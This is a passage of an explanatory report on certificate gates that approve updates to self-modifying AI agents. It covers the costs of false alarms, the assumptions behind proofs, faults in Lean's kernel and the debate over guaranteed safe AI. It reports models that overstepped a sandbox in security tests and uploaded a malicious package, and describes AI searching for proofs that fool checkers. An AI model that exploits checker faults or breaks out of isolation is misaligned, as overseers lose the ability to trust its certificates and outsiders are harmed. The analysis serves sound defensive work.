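Researchers can rarely count everything that a restriction on updates rules out, but *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) does so for an agent that repairs very small programs. Each program combines eight true-or-false inputs in a tree of seven operators. Four operators each combine two inputs, two more combine those results, and the last produces the output. Each operator is AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true). All seven start as AND, and the agent has to change them until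 the program matches a given table of outputs.

If the agent may change only the bottom four operators, it can reach 3^4 = 81 different tables. If it may change all seven, it can reach 3^7 = 2,187, so the narrow rule excludes 96% of them. For a program with four inputs, the counts are 9 and 27. The excluded share grows with the number of inputs, and under the narrow rule a program with 16 inputs could reach only one in every 2,187 of the tables it could reach by changing all its operators.

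Lu also proves that one target cannot be reached under the narrow rule. The target output is true if the first four inputs are all true or the last four are all true. Suppose the first four are true and the last four are false, so the correct output is true. AND, OR and XOR all return false when both inputs are false, so the half of the tree that handles the last four inputs returns false. The top operator is fixed as AND, so the whole program returns false regardless of the bottom operators.

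A better search method doesn't help the agent reach such targets. When the agent could change every operator and learned from each failed attempt, it needed about 10 checker calls on average instead of 1,094, but it could still reach only the same 2,187 tables. Similarly, a cleverer agent may be quicker to find updates that a gate accepts, but it can't install one that the gate refuses.

How much a restriction limits the agent therefore depends on whether the agent can get the same behaviour another way. If a gate refuses A because of how it handles `d`, the agent can reword A or add `w = 10` at the end. If a gate locks part of the program, the agent permanently loses any behaviour that requires changing that part. Locking the delivery agent's objective module mostly excludes changes the owners want to exclude, but it also excludes a faster way to calculate the same score.

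### Who bears the cost

The agent's users lose the improvements the gate refuses. Suppose each harmless update would make the agent 0.1% more productive and the gains multiply. All 990 would make it about 2.7 times as productive, but the 693 the gate accepts would only double its productivity. The real loss could be smaller, because the agent can rewrite some refused updates in a form the gate accepts, or larger, because the most ambitious updates may be the hardest to analyse.

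This loss may still be acceptable. Without the gate, the agent would install 297 more harmless updates and 10 harmful ones, so the gate is worthwhile if a broken goal is more than about 30 times as bad as a lost improvement. Loosening the gate by letting the model choose the input values would allow about 26 more harmless updates than Evident does, along with about two harmful ones. That would be worthwhile only if a broken goal were less than about 12 times as bad as a lost improvement.

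Having people review 307 refusals at half an hour each would take about 150 hours, or 15 hours for each harmful update. If reviewers can overturn refusals, the gate is only as reliable as they are. They can make mistakes, and after seeing 30 false alarms for every real one, they may start to approve updates out of habit. Souyris and Delmas found checking alarms by hand slow and error-prone, so they insisted on reducing false alarms to zero.

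People may also switch the gate off. O'Callahan (2017), in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, recalls the conventional wisdom that nobody would use a tool with many false alarms, but notes that some groups of developers now tolerate them. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, write that developers who face thousands of warnings lose trust in a tool and suppress its reports. They cite evidence that 50.8% of these suppressions no longer hide any current warning but could hide a real one later. Similarly, if an agent's owners granted a permanent exception for some kind of update, it could let a bad update through later. An exception for the exact text of one update is safer because it doesn't extend to later updates.

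False alarms can also make an agent's work worse if the agent acts on them. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) passed warnings from a static analyser to three language models as they wrote code. Some tasks required a web server that accepts connections from outside its container, and the analyser flagged the setting that allows this as a security risk. Although instructed to put the task first, the models removed the setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the program would otherwise have worked, which can leave the server unreachable.

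The analysers in this study match patterns and aren't sound. On one set of tasks, 39% to 52% of the working programs they flagged passed a separate security test. The three models were small or medium-sized, and stronger ones may be better at recognising a mistaken warning. Still, the result suggests a risk for gates that explain their refusals. If a gate rejects a new planner because of how it handles urgent messages, the agent might stop handling them altogether. The gate would then accept the update, and `w` would still be 10, but the agent would be less useful than if it had kept its old planner.

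### Whether AI-written proofs lower the price

Some false alarms happen only because nobody has found a proof in time, and these should become less common as AI systems get better at writing proofs. The self-modifying Lean agents described earlier, for example, more than tripled the share of test problems they could solve. A gate that requires proofs could use such agents without trusting them, because a faulty proof leads only to a refusal.

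The test problems were mathematical, however, so the improvement doesn't show how much effort it would take to certify an update. Each problem came with an exact statement to prove, but the owners of a new planner first have to decide what counts as keeping the goal. Faster proof search also can't help with harmless updates that have no proof in the gate's theory.

Evident reports the cost of a related task on real software. With GPT-5.5, each warning cost about $0.50 in model use and took about 10 minutes, mostly for Eva's analysis. At that rate, processing all 307 refusals would cost about $150 and take 51 hours on one machine, or much less time on several. This is far cheaper than paying a reviewer for 150 hours, but a sound gate would also need a proof that each harness covers everything the update can do.

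Proof that a change is safe can also lead people to accept more changes. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that formal checks let cautious engineers of distributed systems make bolder design choices without taking on more risk. It also reports that CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, let Airbus improve the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12%. An agent's owners might likewise refuse a radically new planner if they had only test results, but install it if it came with a proof.

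## What every certificate takes for granted

Owners who install a radically new planner because it came with a proof are relying on more than the proof. A certificate is a conditional statement. For the delivery agent's stored goal, it has roughly this form:

```
if    "w is 10 after the update" is what the owners meant by keeping the goal,
      the model of the machine and its inputs is accurate,
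      the checker accepts only valid proofs, and
      nothing outside the model changes the agent,
then  the update keeps the goal
```

If one of these conditions is false, the update may still be harmless, but the certificate is no longer evidence of that. Update C is an example of how a specification can fail to capture what it was meant to. The other conditions can fail even for an update as simple as A.

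### Update A on a real computer

The proof for A relied on the rule that `(w + d) - d` equals `w`, which can fail for floating-point numbers. Double-precision numbers, or doubles, keep only 53 significant binary digits. Near 10^17, neighbouring doubles are 16 apart. Suppose the agent stores `w` and `d` as doubles, and someone sends a message in which `d` is 10^17:

```
exact value of w + d     100000000000000010
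nearest doubles          100000000000000000 and 100000000000000016
w = w + d                100000000000000016
w = w - d                16
```

The exact sum is closer to the upper double, so the computer rounds up and `w` ends at 16. This changes the agent's choice between a plan that costs 20 in fuel and arrives two minutes late and one that costs 45 and arrives on time. The plans score 40 and 45 with `w` at 10, but 52 and 45 with `w` at 16. If `d` is 10^18, neighbouring doubles are 128 apart, so the 10 is lost in rounding, `w` ends at 0, and the agent ignores lateness.

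The proof is valid, but the policy's rule doesn't match how the machine computes. The original limit on `d`, between 0 and 5, would have prevented the problem by keeping `w + d` below 16. Doubles in that range are so close together that rounding after the subtraction brings `w` back to exactly 10, even if `d` is a fraction.

A policy with accurate floating-point rules would make the proof depend on that limit. Anyone can send a message, so it would be unwise to assume that senders respect the limit, but the update can enforce it:

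```
if not (0 <= d <= 5):
    d = 0
```

The gate can then prove the limit from the code. The test `d < 0 or d > 5` would not be equivalent, because both comparisons are false for NaN, the floating-point value for an undefined result. The test would let NaN through, and `w` would become NaN as well.

Whole numbers can cause similar trouble. Bernardi and colleagues ran the same factorial program in two languages. Haskell returned the correct 33-digit value for 30!, but OCaml returned 458793068007522304, because its ordinary integers have a fixed size and wrap around when a result is too large.

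### Where verified systems have failed

Distributed systems, which run on several computers that must stay consistent with one another, provide some evidence about which conditions fail in practice. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three that had machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
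|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, a build tool could report that any program had passed, even one that asserted a falsehood |
| Specification | 2 | A specification didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once |
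| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The researchers demonstrated the missing requirement by changing seven lines of the server to disable its protection against duplicate requests. The altered server still passed verification. The server's developers didn't accept that this was a bug because, unlike the researchers, they didn't take the correctness property to include exactly-once execution.

The absence of protocol bugs is strong evidence for verification, since the researchers searched specifically for them and spent more than eight months on the study. Developers of four unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs in one year, although those systems were larger and in wide use. A verified component can break a verified property only if it contains a bug and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides that bug, whereas a single bug in the connecting code can be enough. The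 three verified systems were research prototypes, so the exact proportions may not hold for other systems.

Fonseca and colleagues recommend breaking a program on purpose to see whether verification fails. The delivery agent's owners could submit an update that sets `w` to 3, and then submit update C. If the gate accepted C, they would learn that their specification lacked a condition on behaviour.

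A more recent case concerns a compression program that its developers had proved correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the application code, but did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026), Lean's developers fixed a runtime fault in which the calculation of a memory block's size could overflow. As with update A, the fault arose because computer arithmetic didn't behave like arithmetic on ordinary whole numbers.

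### Proof checkers with faults

A proof checker can be small, which makes its correctness one of the easier conditions to trust. But Lean's kernel, which L3M's theorems depend on, turned out in 2026 to have several faults.

In July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean's kernel accepted even though it was invalid. Brossard (2026) explains in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that the kernel did not check whether an expression for extracting part of a data structure referred to the right kind of structure. With some further steps, a proof could use this bug to treat one kind of object as another and derive 0 = 1. Any statement follows from 0 = 1, including the statement that an update keeps the agent's goal.

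The false proof also passed Nanoda, a checker written independently by other programmers. Brossard concludes that a second check was not enough protection against this flaw. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that Nanoda had a fault unrelated to the kernel's, and that Kumar's proof exploited both. A second checker protects well against accidents, because an honest mistake is unlikely to trigger two different faults, but it protects less well against someone who searches for a proof that passes both checkers.

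AI systems are already good at this kind of search. Kumar had AI help, according to the Lean developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find another kernel fault (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). GPT-5.6 also helped Trail of Bits find a fault outside the kernel, in a function that extracts pieces of text (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

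As noted earlier, a gate can use AI-written proofs without trusting their author, but a faulty proof leads to a refusal only if the checker detects the fault. An agent that keeps submitting proofs until one passes is also testing the checker, whether or not it means to.

The owners can reduce the risk by running the checker in a process that executes none of the agent's code, since only a program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit Hulin's fault. After each repair, they should recheck the certificates of all earlier updates, as Brossard advises for existing proofs, because one false certificate breaks the induction for every later version. Defenders can use the same search methods. AI testing exposed three kernel faults that the developers fixed by September, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

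### Influences from outside the model

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. In each test, the model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

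Nobody had issued a formal certificate for these tests, but one would have depended on the tests being isolated. Even a correct proof that an isolated program can't harm outsiders would not have applied here, because the isolation assumption was false. The error was also hard to notice, and Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents.

For the delivery agent, a proof that no instruction in an update writes to `w` assumes that nothing else writes there. Another program, a hardware fault, or an administrator with a debugging tool could change the weight.

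The certificate also has to describe the program that is actually running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) presents a partial solution, in which an agent's developer supplies cryptographic proof that a particular open-source safety filter ran when the agent produced a response. The paper warns against advertising this as proof of safety, because the agent can still be unsafe even when the right filter runs.

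### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want certificates for what AI systems do in the physical world as well as for their code. Max Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Both then joined Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), who proposed a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

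- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model

Certifying that `w` stays at 10 requires a world model containing little more than the rules of a programming language, but certifying that parcels arrive on time would require one that covers traffic, weather and drivers.

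Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that such models are out of reach in the near term. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their guarantee covered only faults in the code. Software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, according to one analysis that Dickson cites. Dickson argues that biology is even harder to model, because predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a good enough model, someone would have to measure the starting conditions and confirm that the actual machine matched the one in the proof.

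One reader replied to Dickson's post that advocates had proposed something narrower, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain known pathogens, which doesn't require a model of the human body. Agustin Martinez Suñe objected to Dickson's claim that advocates promise a zero failure rate, because a specification can instead set a limit on the probability of harm.

Both replies are fair, and the methods in earlier sections suggest another. A world model can be inexact if it is an over-approximation. For example, a synthesizer could refuse every sequence that resembles a listed pathogen, though it would also refuse some harmless ones. It is harder to know whether an over-approximation can include everything that might happen and still permit useful actions.

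This looks doubtful for human behaviour. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, asks how anyone could soundly over-approximate human psychology. A model of how people might react to arbitrary text would have to allow almost any reaction, so it would rule out almost nothing the AI system might write. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its research areas but acknowledges that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

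Probabilities make the specification more realistic, but the model still has to be right about what can happen. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) estimates its world model from logs of an agent's past actions. A shield restricts the actions open to the controller, which is the model that chooses among them. The main theorem has this form:

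```
with probability at least 1 - δ over the logs:
    every controller behind the shield reaches an unsafe state
    within T steps with probability at most ε
```

The bound covers every controller, so an agent could replace its model without invalidating the certificate. But the theorem assumes that each action can lead only to outcomes in a set fixed for that action. If an action leads to an outcome outside its set, the bound no longer applies.

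Specifications have limits of their own. Robin Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no finite specification can fully capture an ambiguous concept such as harm. Young treats the concept as a random variable O and the specification as a variable I, and claims that I always carries less information about O than O contains:

```
I(O; I) < H(O)
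```

Standard information theory shows only that the left side can't exceed the right. Young gets a strict inequality by assuming that the concept is external to the specification in a way that leaves part of the concept uncaptured, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The argument therefore adds little to the intuition that harm is hard to define, and it doesn't apply to a goal with an exact definition, such as fuel cost plus 10 times the number of minutes late.

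### What ARIA's programme has built

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test the larger ambition in a £59 million programme, which Dalrymple led at first. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical areas such as energy grids and clinical trials.

ARIA has since changed direction twice. In November 2025, it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Later, ARIA dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and moved its main applications to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes this to AI progressing faster than it had projected, and to its hypothesis that high-risk AI might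 not become openly available proving wrong.

The results so far are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. It is still developing and testing applications with industrial partners. Other teams are working on formal languages for world models and specifications. None of this settles the dispute, because ARIA changed course before testing guarantees for physical systems on the scale it had planned, citing the pace of AI rather than the difficulty of modelling.

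Critics have fewer objections to the new focus. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls the biological models "wildly past the state of the art". He broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work. Ammann, who now directs the programme, notes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

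AI can now do much of the proving. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a pipeline that translates cryptographic code written for real use into Lean. Existing libraries supply the mathematics the code should implement, and AI provers complete the proofs. Users then also have to trust the translation tools and the libraries' definitions.

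Ammann expects this to happen generally. As proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people need better ways to examine them. The programme also plans to use monitors that check whether observations still fit the mathematical model of the environment. If the delivery agent's certificate assumed that `d` was between 0 and 5, such a monitor could stop update A when a message arrived with `d` at 10^17, before the agent added `d` to `w`.
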